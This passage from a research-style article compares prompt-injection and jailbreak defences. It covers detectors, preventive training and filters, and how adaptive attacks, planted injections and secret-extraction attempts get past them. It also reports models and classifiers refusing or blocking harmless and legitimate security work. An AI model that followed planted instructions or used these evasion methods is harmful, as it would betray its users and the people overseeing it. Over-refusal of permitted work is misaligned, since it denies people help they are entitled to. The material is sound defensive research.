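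The harm of a wrongful block depends on what the user gets instead, so Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model justifies a lower threshold than a refusal would. Telling users about the switch makes the safeguard less accurate. In a statement that Willison quoted, Anthropic explained that it had first hidden its safeguard against requests aimed at developing rival models because attackers can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore has to be robust. It said a hidden one can aim at a narrower target and raise very few false alarms. Anthropic nevertheless decided that hiding the safeguard had been wrong, because users should know which safeguards are in place.

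### Who gets blocked by mistake

False alarms fall unevenly across users. If they were spread evenly, someone with 100 exchanges a day would trigger one about every 20 days at a rate of 0.05%. But if the 5,000 false alarms in the example all fell on 10,000 exchanges about virology, the classifier would block half of them, and most other users would never notice it.

Harmless text that uses the vocabulary of attacks is a common source of false alarms. Munirathinam's sequence-matching detector roughly quadrupled the false alarms on the NotInject prompts but added none on another dataset with 56 harmless prompts. A developer who had tested only on the second dataset would have missed the problem.

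Test sets are also often too small to measure the false-alarm rates that matter in production. If a detector raises no false alarms on 56 clean texts, its true rate could still be about 5%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 clean texts without a false alarm, and those texts would have to resemble the company's own traffic. Munirathinam points out that reported rates for some trained classifiers are below 1% because their developers tested them on data from the same source as the training data.

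Security professionals are wrongly blocked for a different reason. Testing a client's defences involves breaking in, gaining higher privileges and writing exploits, the same steps an attacker takes. Anthropic classes this as "high-risk dual use" and says that the legitimate and harmful cases differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the text can't determine this, however accurately it reads.

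Biology has the same difficulty. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure collapse. In both fields, Anthropic checks the person instead of the text, giving vetted professionals access to models with looser safeguards.

Some of the improvement since Fable 5 comes from changing the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session of Claude Code, its coding agent. This is partly because the company now lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 also blocks much less purely defensive work, such as fixing known flaws, than Fable 5 did, though it still blocks more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, according to its Anthropic system card.

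The same announcement gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce the model's ability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of that gap may be chance, and Anthropic may have meant to block some of the steps that the classifiers blocked. But the benchmark contains no attackers, so every blocked step was part of a legitimate task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the model scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened.

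### Blocking that helps the attacker

Blocking a document that contains a prompt injection also stops the user's task, so an attacker who only wants to stop the task can do so by planting an injection that the detector will catch.

Suppose an agent reads customer reviews each week and writes a report for a shop's owner. A competitor posts a review containing an obvious injected instruction. If the application stops whenever the detector raises an alarm, the owner gets no report until someone finds and removes the review. The competitor doesn't have to get past any defence or know which model the shop uses. The most familiar kind of injection works best because the competitor wants it to be detected, so a more accurate detector makes the attack more reliable.

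Qin and colleagues measured how often blocking stops a task that would have gone ahead safely. They call this measure FPR-S:

FPR-S = blocked attacks that would have failed / all attacks that would have failed

An ordinary false positive rate counts only clean inputs, so it leaves out attacks that a detector flags even though they would have failed. In a test on Qwen3-8B, Prompt Guard flagged 100% of such attacks with every wording of the prompt, while BASIS flagged about 12% or less. With the strongest protective wording, all 500 attacks would have failed, but by flagging them Prompt Guard in effect turned each one into a successful denial of service.

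The attacks in that test were meant to hijack the model. An attacker who only wanted to block a task would probably do at least as well, even against BASIS, by writing an injection likely to set off both of its probes. Letting a seemingly harmless injection through to an agent also carries some risk, because the planted text stays in the agent's context and might take effect at a later step.

Attackers can also exploit classifiers that look for dangerous content. If a classifier reads the whole prompt, including a web page the user asked about, someone could plant a passage about weapons in that page. The classifier might then block the user's harmless question, or the model might decline to answer because of its refusal training. The user would see a refusal and probably not know that the page caused it.

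An attacker can also use false alarms to wear down the people who check them. Axelsson mentions old advice to defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react. Someone who floods a review queue with obvious but harmless injections could hide a serious one among them.

A narrower response limits the damage. The shop's agent could leave out the one suspicious review and write the report from the others, and the competitor would gain almost nothing. A sanitiser could delete only the planted sentence. Neither works as well when the task depends on a particular document and the detector can't tell which words to remove. Someone who can edit the shared meeting notes that contain Bob's address could make them unusable for every assistant that blocks suspicious documents.

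### What prevention costs harmless users

Preventive defences don't raise alarms, but they affect every harmless exchange. Suppose a defence such as paraphrasing makes one answer in 100 worse. Over 10 million exchanges, it would make 100,000 answers worse, which is 20 times the number of false alarms from a detector with a 0.05% false-alarm rate. The rarity of attacks therefore makes both prevention and detection harder to justify.

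A detector's false alarms are also easier to find than the wrong answers paraphrasing causes. In the résumé example, paraphrasing caused 36 more wrong answers among the 900 honest applicants, and the detector wrongly flagged 18. The manager can reread those 18 résumés but has no way to know which 36 answers paraphrasing made wrong.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests teaches it to refuse some harmless ones too. In tests reported in the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic gave Claude Code 122 cybersecurity requests, half malicious and half permitted, and ran each ten times without separate classifiers. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests, up from 76.6% for the older Sonnet 4.6, but helped with only 91.6% of the permitted ones, down from 97.3%. The trade-off varies between models. Mythos 5 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.6% of the permitted ones.

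Instructions in the prompt can have the same effect. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on single requests about sensitive subjects, with and without the Claude.ai system prompt. The system prompt raised the share of harmful requests it responded to safely from 96.65% to 99.20%, but also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 0.59% to 1.54%. Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6, and the extra refusals were mostly of requests about explosives, including questions on safety procedures and regulations. These refusal rates aren't comparable with the 0.05% refused in production, because every request in the test was about a sensitive subject.

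Limits on an agent's actions remove whole functions. FIDES and CaMeL, for example, left some tasks unfinished. The rules apply to all users, including those whose data contains no attack. However, a company can often predict these losses because the rules are written down, while it has to run tests to discover what a classifier wrongly flags or what a retrained model has forgotten.

### Time and computing power

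Training a model to resist attacks uses computing power once, while most other defences use it on every exchange. The table repeats the figures given earlier for several systems. The developers measured these figures on different models and hardware.

| Defence | Extra work each time | Work in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or delimiters | A few more tokens | None |
| PISanitizer | About 1.8 seconds | None |
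| DataSentinel | About 1.6 seconds | About 3 hours on one GPU |
| MELON | Roughly double the computation | None |
| AgentWatcher | About 8.2 seconds per check | Training, which is optional |
| CaMeL | About 2.8 times the tokens | People write the policies |
| BASIS | Two weighted sums | Labelled examples to train two probes |
| SecPO | None | 18 hours on 16 GPUs |
| Anthropic's probe and classifier | Probably under 1% more computation | Generated data to train both |

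Checking 10 million exchanges with DataSentinel, at 1.6 seconds each, would take about 4,400 hours of machine time. Training Llama-3.1-8B with SecPO took 288 GPU-hours in total. Training takes less machine time at that scale, but the developer has to repeat it for each new model and then test again for lost abilities. A company with a few thousand documents to check would use far less machine time with the detector.

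Checks that reuse the protected model's own calculations, as BASIS and Anthropic's probe do, need almost no extra computation. But a company that rents a closed model has to pay for a separate check or rely on the developer's.

Running a detector takes computing power, but it doesn't always add waiting time. A screening application can start DataSentinel and the main model together. The main task took far longer than the check in the developers' test, so the check would finish first and the manager would wait no longer than before. An agent can't overlap the two as much, because it shouldn't act on a tool's output until the check is finished. An agent that makes 20 tool calls and waits for AgentWatcher each time would take almost three minutes longer.

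## Which kind does better against the same attacks?

Developers usually test a defence on data and attacks they choose themselves, so comparing success rates across papers is unreliable. A few research groups have run both kinds of defence on the same inputs. A detector did best in 2023, while preventive defences did best in 2026. Which preventive defence led depended on the attack, and the one that resisted attacks longest seemed to remove much of the model's ordinary ability.

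### Ten defences on GPT-4 in 2023

For their 2023 comparison, Liu and colleagues used seven language tasks, such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarising. They paired each task as the user's with each task as the attacker's, which made 49 combinations. Their attack combined several hand-written tricks in one injection, and they didn't adapt it to any of the defences. With no defence, GPT-4 scored 0.75 on the attacker's tasks hidden in somebody else's data, almost the same as the 0.76 it scored when the researchers set it those tasks directly.

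The table shows the preventive defences, averaged over the seven user tasks. The last column is the change in GPT-4's performance on clean data.

| Preventive defence | Attack score | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| Warning | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Retokenisation | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Repeating the task | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Delimiters | 0.48 | −0.08 |

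Paraphrasing lowered the attack score most, but it also did the most damage to GPT-4's performance on its tasks. Nearly half of that damage came from grammar correction, where GPT-4's score fell from 0.48 to 0.01, presumably because the paraphraser had already rewritten the sentences that GPT-4 should have corrected. Delimiters reduced the same score to zero, but without that task they would have lowered its performance by only about 0.02. When the user wanted a summary, the warning, the delimiters and the repeated task barely helped, with attack scores between 0.70 and 0.73. GPT-4 also tended to summarise the added instructions along with the text.

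For the five detectors, the measures are the share of attacks missed and the share of clean texts flagged, again averaged over the seven tasks:

| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 94% | 2% |
| Perplexity in windows | 80% | 2% |
| Asking GPT-4 to judge the text | 0% | 41% |
| Checking that the answer suits the task | 40% | 3% |
| Known-answer detection | 4% | 1% |

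Perplexity checks missed nearly every attack because the contaminated texts still read fluently. As a judge, GPT-4 caught every attack, but it also flagged 93% of the clean texts in the hate-speech task and 83% in the spam task. The researchers suspect that its training made it too conservative. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, since they asked GPT-4 whether to let each text through to a chatbot, and many of the texts were abuse or spam. Checking the model's answer worked fairly well for tasks with fixed labels but missed every attack on summaries and grammar correction.

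An attack can succeed only if the detector misses it, so the attack score with known-answer detection in place can't have exceeded 0.04. That is far better than paraphrasing, and known-answer detection wrongly flagged only about one clean text in 100. But this advantage held only against the combined attack. Liu and colleagues also tried simpler attacks, with sentiment analysis as the injected task. When the user's task was grammar correction, known-answer detection missed 76% of one type and 86% of another, and GPT-4 followed most of the attacks that the detector missed. Some of the simpler attacks worked on GPT-4 without disrupting the detector's test instruction.

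### Eight defences on PIArena in 2026

In April 2026, Geng and colleagues published a broader comparison, which tested four defences of each kind on 1,700 items from 13 datasets. The datasets cover question answering, summarising, search and code, and some of the documents are long. By default, the protected model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. For each item, GPT-5 wrote a planted instruction to suit the surrounding text. Each instruction was meant to make the model pass on a phishing link, advertise something, falsely tell the user that their access had run out, or fake a system failure. In many earlier tests, the planted instruction was only meant to make the model print a particular word.

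Besides the combined attack from 2023, the tests included an adaptive, strategy-based attack. A second model rewrites the instruction in ten styles and, if none works, revises them based on the defended system's responses. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights but does learn whether the defence flagged or removed the instruction. Against most of the defences, the attack needed fewer than two rounds on average, and each item took about eight seconds.

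The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. SecAlign++ is the name that Geng and colleagues use for Meta-SecAlign.

| Defence | Kind | Utility without attack | Combined attack succeeds | Strategy-based attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Prevention | 0.74 | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | Prevention | 0.58 | 7% | 21% |
| DataFilter | Prevention | 0.63 | 22% | 58% |
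| PromptArmor | Prevention | 0.74 | 58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | Detection | 0.55 | 12% | 45% |
| Prompt Guard | Detection | 0.66 | 25% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | Detection | 0.15 | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | Detection | 0.72 | 22% | 79% |

(The paper's prose gives DataFilter a success rate of 52% under the combined attack, but that is the utility figure from the neighbouring column.)

PISanitizer was the best choice against the combined attack, stopping nearly all attempts without reducing utility, but it hardly worked against the strategy-based attack. A plain instruction with no tricks around it succeeded 11% of the time, more often than the combined attack, possibly because it draws less of the attention that PISanitizer looks for. The choice of adaptive attack matters just as much. On one question-answering dataset, two search methods borrowed from jailbreak research got past PISanitizer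 5% of the time, while the strategy-based attack got past it 85% of the time.

Among the defences that still answered most questions, SecAlign++ had the lowest attack success rate under the strategy-based attack, ranging from 2% on one set of long documents to 44% on news summaries. Its utility without an attack was 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the undefended model, but some of that gap may have nothing to do with the defence, because SecAlign++ is a retrained version of Llama and the undefended model probably has a different base. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, tested the 8B version against its own Llama base on two of the question-answering datasets and found no loss (79.0% with the defence and 73.5% without). It did lose ability on SEP, a different benchmark, where its score fell from 91.3% to 78.7%.

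Geng and colleagues also report that SecAlign++ had an average utility of 0.45 under the strategy-based attack, but that average is hard to trust. Every preventive defence has a utility of exactly zero on all six long-document datasets under this attack, even where only 2% of the attacks succeeded, which looks like a measurement fault. On the other seven datasets, SecAlign++ had an average utility of 0.83 under the attack and 0.77 without it.

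Attention Tracker had the lowest attack success rates in the table, but it is useless at its default setting because it flagged so many clean texts that utility was 0.03 or less on eight of the 13 datasets. DataSentinel did worse than SecAlign++ in every column. It kept its utility on most short texts but lost it on long ones, where it flagged clean documents. PIGuard preserved utility nearly as well as PISanitizer but let through five times as many combined attacks, although it did slightly better against the strategy-based attack.

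The best preventive defences therefore beat the best detectors on this benchmark, but PromptArmor did worse than most of the detectors. It had missed almost nothing with GPT-4.1 as the guard, so its poor result here may be due more to the guard model than to the method.

The ranking changes again when the attacker has the protected model's weights. On the news summaries, a search guided by those weights succeeded 63% of the time against the undefended model, 86% against SecAlign++, 11% against PISanitizer, 2% against PIGuard and never against DataSentinel. The search tunes its text to the model that writes the summary, so a separate detector that isn't used in the search probably has an advantage.

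### Agents and undefended models

Geng and colleagues found that most of the eight newer defences did well on the 2023 benchmark, on which all ten earlier defences had proved insufficient. No attack got past any of the detectors, and at most 7% got past PISanitizer, SecAlign++ and DataFilter, but PromptArmor let through 31%.

Results for agents were more mixed. The next table covers two benchmarks in which GPT-4o ran the agent and the attacks were fixed and hand-written. The researchers did not report utility for the detectors.

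| Defence | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attacks succeed | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 42% | 0.56 | 40% |
| PISanitizer | 0.63 | 7% | 0.43 | 7% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.19 | 0% | 0.07 | 4% |
| DataFilter | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 | 3% |
| PromptArmor | 0.38 | 6% | 0.06 | 1% |
| DataSentinel | – | 32% | – | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | – | 22% | – | 28% |
| Attention Tracker | – | 6% | – | 1% |
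| PIGuard | – | 15% | – | 4% |

On AgentDojo, the preventive defences kept attack success at 8% or less, and with two of them the agent completed more tasks than it did undefended. On AgentDyn they stopped nearly as many attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Utility fell from 0.56 to 0.06 with PromptArmor, possibly because the sanitiser deletes AgentDyn's helpful third-party instructions along with the attacks, leaving the agent stuck. The SecAlign++ rows aren't a fair test of the method. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o, so a different model must have run the agent. In its developers' own tests, the 70B version of SecAlign++ scored 84.5% on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks.

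The order reversed on WASP, a set of tasks on web pages. PISanitizer and PromptArmor did not reduce attack success, with 38% and 37% of attacks succeeding compared with 37% without a defence. Prompt Guard let through 2%, and PIGuard and Attention Tracker let through none. The test used a simplified version of the benchmark with 84 single-page cases.

Geng and colleagues also tested models without any added defence, planting the plain instruction in short question-answering passages. These are the results as of April 2026:

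| Model | Attacks succeed | Questions still answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 0.97 |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the figures still show that a model can need added defences even after its developer's own training, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini on its instruction hierarchy. Refusal training couldn't help either, because the researchers told GPT-5 to avoid planted tasks that a model would refuse as harmful. Size made no visible difference among the open-weight models, with 85% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen and 86% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. In 2023, though, Liu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, and suspected this was because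 such models follow instructions better.

### Long documents

*LongPIBench*, from August 2026, has four tasks with long inputs, and one of them is résumé screening. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a job description and 100 invented résumés, and asked whether each candidate was qualified. In the doctored versions, the planted text pretended to come from someone with authority over the hiring decision. These are the results for seven of the nine detectors:

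| Detector | Clean résumés flagged | Doctored résumés missed |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 99% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 35% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 42% |
| PIShield | 0% | 45% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0% | 100% |

None of these detectors would be usable for screening résumés. Known-answer detection, which did best in 2023, flagged every clean résumé, and its successor, DataSentinel, flagged all but one. Splitting the documents into shorter segments helped the detectors catch more attacks but also raised more false alarms, and no segment size gave a good balance.

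Prevention failed just as badly. The attack succeeded every time against a warning, against delimiters and against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign, and 96% of the time when the application repeated the question after the résumé. PromptLocate reduced the rate to 32%. In this test, it searched the résumés that DataSentinel flagged as contaminated and deleted the passage it identified as planted. DataSentinel also flagged nearly all of the clean résumés, so PromptLocate must have searched almost all of those for something to delete. The study measured only attack success for preventive defences, so the damage to honest applicants is unknown.

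On real résumés from a careers website, the attack succeeded 42% of the time against the undefended model and 100% of the time against the trained model, Meta-SecAlign 8B. PromptLocate again did best, with the attack succeeding 26% of the time.

To isolate the effect of length, the researchers varied how much of a research paper they showed the model in the paper-review task. The attack never succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 8B with only the abstract, and succeeded 2% of the time with two more sections. With the whole paper it succeeded 78% of the time, although the study's main results report 100% for the same task. The undefended model obeyed more than 90% of the injections at every length, so the extra text mostly weakened the defence. The researchers don't know whether a long text dilutes the defence's signal or whether the injection's position matters.

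Their comparison with older, shorter benchmarks is less reliable. Meta-SecAlign 8B let through at most 1% of attacks on three of those benchmarks and 78% on average on LongPIBench. The paper says both figures come from the combined attack. But 78% is the average for the stronger impersonation attack, so part of the gap may come from the attack rather than the benchmark's length.

GPT-5.6, a much newer model, was also vulnerable without an added defence. Averaged over the four tasks, the impersonation attack succeeded 61% of the time, while the model gave the attacker's preferred answer 8% of the time when there was no attack.

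### Why the scores are hard to compare

Under attack, a preventive defence can fail in two ways: the model obeys the attacker, or it answers the user badly. Geng and colleagues score detectors only on the first. Penman points out that a detector that blocks everything necessarily scores 0% attack success, so Attention Tracker's 0% does not mean the same as a low rate for a system that still answers.

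Counting a blocked input as a wrong answer puts the two kinds on one scale, but the result then depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share q of all inputs is contaminated, and PIGuard delivers nothing useful on any of them. Its utility on PIArena would be 0.72 × (1 − q), and that of SecAlign++ would stay at about 0.58. The two are equal when

0.72 × (1 − q) = 0.58, which gives q ≈ 0.19

PIGuard would therefore give users more correct answers unless about a fifth of all inputs were contaminated, even though it lets through far more attacks. It would never give more correct answers than PISanitizer, because PISanitizer's utility was 0.74 without an attack and 0.73 under the combined attack.

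Blocking also hides how many attacks would have failed anyway. Qin and colleagues designed BASIS to reduce the needless refusals that result from blocking such attacks. Without a defence, Qwen3-4B ignored 44% of the plain injections in PIArena. If a detector blocks those inputs, users lose answers, but a benchmark that records only attack success doesn't count that loss against the detector.

Geng and colleagues ran every defence at its default settings, which for a detector include a threshold chosen on other data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how much this matters by running 15 detectors on the tool outputs that an AgentDojo agent would read. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean outputs, including a message confirming a password update, which would have stopped about 60% of the tasks. PIGuard's 15% attack success on AgentDojo in the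 PIArena comparison does not reflect these false positives.

When its threshold was raised to hold false alarms to 1%, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of the AgentDojo injections. It caught 95.1% on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, but its training data had included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The 15 detectors' rankings on BIPIA were unrelated to their rankings on AgentDojo.

Liu also found that some newer detectors do far better than those in PIArena. At the same 1% false alarm rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the AgentDojo injections, up from 9.5% for the first version. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 classifier trained on text that resembles an agent's tool outputs, caught 82.2% of them and all of the injections on a second agent benchmark, with almost no false alarms on either. These results are for fixed attacks, and Liu chose each threshold on the same clean data used in the test, which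 favours the detectors. Tool outputs are also shorter than the documents in LongPIBench, where Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% of the clean résumés.

A model's skill at detecting injections doesn't show how well it resists them, either. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 16 models as detectors of injections in web pages and used 15 of them as agents on the same pages. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but still followed it while carrying out a task. The best detectors also flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of the harmless pages.

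The last difficulty is the judge, Qwen3-4B, which PIArena uses to decide whether a response has completed the planted task. Geng and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and found 98 correct. That is accurate enough for a single attempt, but the strategy-based attack makes up to about 100 attempts per item and stops at the first one the judge accepts, so the chance of wrongly recording a success grows with each attempt.

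Penman found this while testing a preventive defence of his own, which edits a model's internal states wherever the text is untrusted. PIArena's judge counted 69 successes in 400 items, and a second, stronger judge confirmed 33 of them. Most of the rejected responses simply answered the user's question. In a second run, in which the search carried on after such mistakes, the first judge accepted 91 of about 36,000 responses and the second confirmed 10. That is one false success in roughly 450 responses. If such errors were independent, 100 attempts would produce at least one of them on about 20% of items:

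1 − (1 − 1/450)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20

The mistakes matter most for strong defences. Nearly every attack on the undefended model succeeded, and the second judge overturned only 11 of 400. The 21% for SecAlign++ comes from the same search and the same judge, so it is probably too high. The true gap between SecAlign++ and the weaker defences is therefore probably wider than the table shows. Penman rechecked only the responses the first judge had accepted, so any successes the first judge missed are still uncounted.

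## What changes when the attacker adapts?

Most published success rates come from fixed attack sets written without the tested defence in mind. PIArena found that PISanitizer let through 4% of attempts with a fixed attack, but 86% with one that adjusted to the defence's responses.

The success rate on a fixed set is an average. An attacker who can study the defence looks for any text that works, so what matters is

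max hit(a), over every text a that the attacker can find

where hit(a) is 1 when attack a works against the defence and 0 when it doesn't.

Suppose a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 known planted sentences. The attack success rate on that set is at most 1%, but an applicant needs only one sentence that gets through, and it doesn't have to be in the set. The developer may also have trained the filter on sentences much like the test sentences, in which case the 1% mostly reflects memorization.

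### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers had already met this problem with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after an attacker changes it slightly. Nasr and colleagues recall that other researchers regularly used variants of simple, well-known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences. Detection did no better than prevention. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered pictures. The main exception to these failures was adversarial training that searches for new attacks during training, but it protected only against the kinds of change that the search covered. SecPO applies the same idea to prompt injection.

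Text is harder to attack automatically than images are. A short program finds better attacks on image models than any person could. For language models, one widely used gradient-guided method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a string of 20 tokens, and skilled people often do better by trial and error. When such a program fails, the reason may therefore be a weak attack rather than a strong defence. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade ago, because many developers only reuse old lists of attacks or run a general-purpose program with little computation.

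### Twelve defences under tailored attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported tests of twelve published defences. For each one, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to succeed: gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning, search led by a language model, or human testers. They checked successful attacks by hand to avoid the errors of an automatic judge. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own papers.

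| Defence | Group | Kind | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Protective prompt | Prevention | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Protective prompt | Prevention | Above 95% |
| RPO | Protective prompt | Prevention | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Prevention | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prevention | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Prevention | 96% |
| Protect AI's classifier | Filter | Detection | Above 90% |
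| Prompt Guard | Filter | Detection | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Detection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Detection | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Hidden secret | Detection | Above 80% |
| MELON | Hidden secret | Detection | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

RPO uses an optimiser to find wording that protects a model against jailbreaks, and circuit breakers also target jailbreaks. The other defences in the table were tested against prompt injection. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

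Adaptive attacks got past both kinds of defence, even though spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign 2%. PIGuard held up best among the filters, but adaptive attacks still succeeded against it in most cases. The success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the researchers mostly tested each one on its developer's own benchmark. The figure for DataSentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, not an ordinary success rate, and it was about as high as without a defence.

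DataSentinel's failure is the most surprising, since its developers had trained it against a simulated attacker and it had mostly held up in their tests. Nasr and colleagues got past it every time on two of the tasks from those tests, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The simulated attacker had looked for a single string that worked across many examples, which is probably only a small part of what a real attacker could try. With MELON, knowing the defence's design raised the attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

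The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching, 69 against MELON and 123 against the filters, even at their strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. One person working alone would presumably do worse than the group.

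Nasr and colleagues did not measure how much an attack costs, and they accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. They conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, so developers should try as hard as possible to break their own defences and report that they failed. The study leaves out two of the stronger designs. None of the twelve defences it tested limits an agent's actions by fixed rules, as CaMeL does, and it did not test Anthropic's classifiers, which paid red-teamers attacked for thousands of hours with few serious successes.

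Newer models resist jailbreaks much better, but adaptive attacks still account for most of the successful ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, in which three judge models voted on every apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search jailbroke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests.

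### How much of the failure comes from adapting

A defence can also fail against attacks that nobody adapted to it. To separate these failures from those caused by adaptation, Jia and colleagues ran existing and adapted attacks on the same defences, varying both the user's task and the attacker's. Their two benchmarks were the seven language tasks from 2023 and a set of multiple-choice questions.

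The tests of StruQ and SecAlign used the versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the developers had released. An existing gradient-guided attack scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ on the two benchmarks, so adapting it made little difference, raising both scores to 1.00. Against SecAlign, the existing attack scored 0.24 and 0.72, and the adapted one 0.46 and 0.88. The developers had reported scores of 0.04 and 0 for this type of attack, mostly with a single injected command. Much of the gap between their scores and the new ones therefore came from testing more varied tasks rather than from adapting the attack.

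Adapting an attack doesn't always improve it. The hand-written attack scored 0.06 against SecAlign on the language tasks, and the adapted version scored 0.04. Jia and colleagues suspect that the adapted version was too long for the model to handle well. Progent's good result against an adapted attack may have a similar explanation, so an adaptive test is less informative when its attack is weak.

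To beat a detector, an attacker's text must both get past it and hijack the model. In the test on Attention Tracker, doing both was not much harder than doing either. On the language tasks, the detector missed none of the hand-written attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. On the multiple-choice questions, it missed 69% of the hand-written attacks and 100% of the adapted ones. Every adapted text that got past the detector also made the model give the attacker's answer. The gradient-guided tests used only 50 and 25 examples, and Attention Tracker ran on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

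Two defences failed even when the attacker did not adapt. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini on its instruction hierarchy, but under the ordinary hand-written attack the model scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks, about the same as the 0.71 and 0.73 it scored on the users' tasks when there was no attack. Prompt Guard caught every attack but also flagged 89% and 84% of the clean texts.

The study also found that StruQ and SecAlign made Llama perform worse. A judge preferred StruQ's answers to the undefended model's 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36% of the time, whereas two equally good models would each win about half. On the language tasks, the undefended model scored 0.65, StruQ 0.54 and SecAlign 0.48.

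### A check that held

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, found one simple defence that an adaptive attacker couldn't get past. They tested the middle case between jailbreaking and prompt injection, in which a user tries to extract an application's confidential instructions. The system prompt contained three secrets: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Google's safety filters off, served as both the application and the attacker. The attacker sent ten messages a round, saw the replies, and based the next round on the messages that had worked best.

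The researchers tried nine setups for up to 500 rounds each. They counted a setup as broken when a single reply revealed nearly everything, which usually meant all three secrets.

| Setup | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No defence | Broken in round 9 |
| Input check (fixed patterns and a language model) | Broken in round 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | Broken in round 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | Broken in round 84 |
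| Ranking of instructions, stated in the prompt | Broken in round 247 |
| Rules before and after the user's message | Broken in round 277 |
| All defences except the output check | Fragments leaked, but no secret |
| Output check alone | No leak |
| All defences together | No leak |

A test that stopped after 25 rounds would have been misleading, because only the undefended setup had broken completely by then. The other setups' scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to almost the maximum in a single round.

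The output check is plain code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Only the two setups that included it held, each through three runs of 5,000 attacks. (The paper counts 15,000 attacks in all, although six runs of that size would make 30,000.) Deep and colleagues give three reasons why it held. First, the code looks only at the reply, so it doesn't matter what the attacker has persuaded the model to do. Second, the same reply always gets the same verdict, so an attacker can't use clever wording to change the decision. Third, the secrets form a short, known list, whereas there are endless ways to ask for them. The input check was also a detector, but it had to recognise those requests.

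This check has a much narrower task than most detectors. Somebody has to know in advance exactly which strings must not leave the application. The check would not protect the hiring manager, because "yes" is not a secret, and it would not stop an email from going to the wrong address.

The perfect score also partly reflects how leaks were counted. The counting program looked for exact matches, as the check did, so the check blocked almost exactly what the program could count. A reworded or encoded secret would escape both, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only single messages, not long conversations, and most of them work for a company that sells this kind of testing. Their advice to keep secrets out of prompts is still sound, because a model can't reveal a password it never receives.

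### Success by number of attempts

In that test, persistence did most of the damage. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

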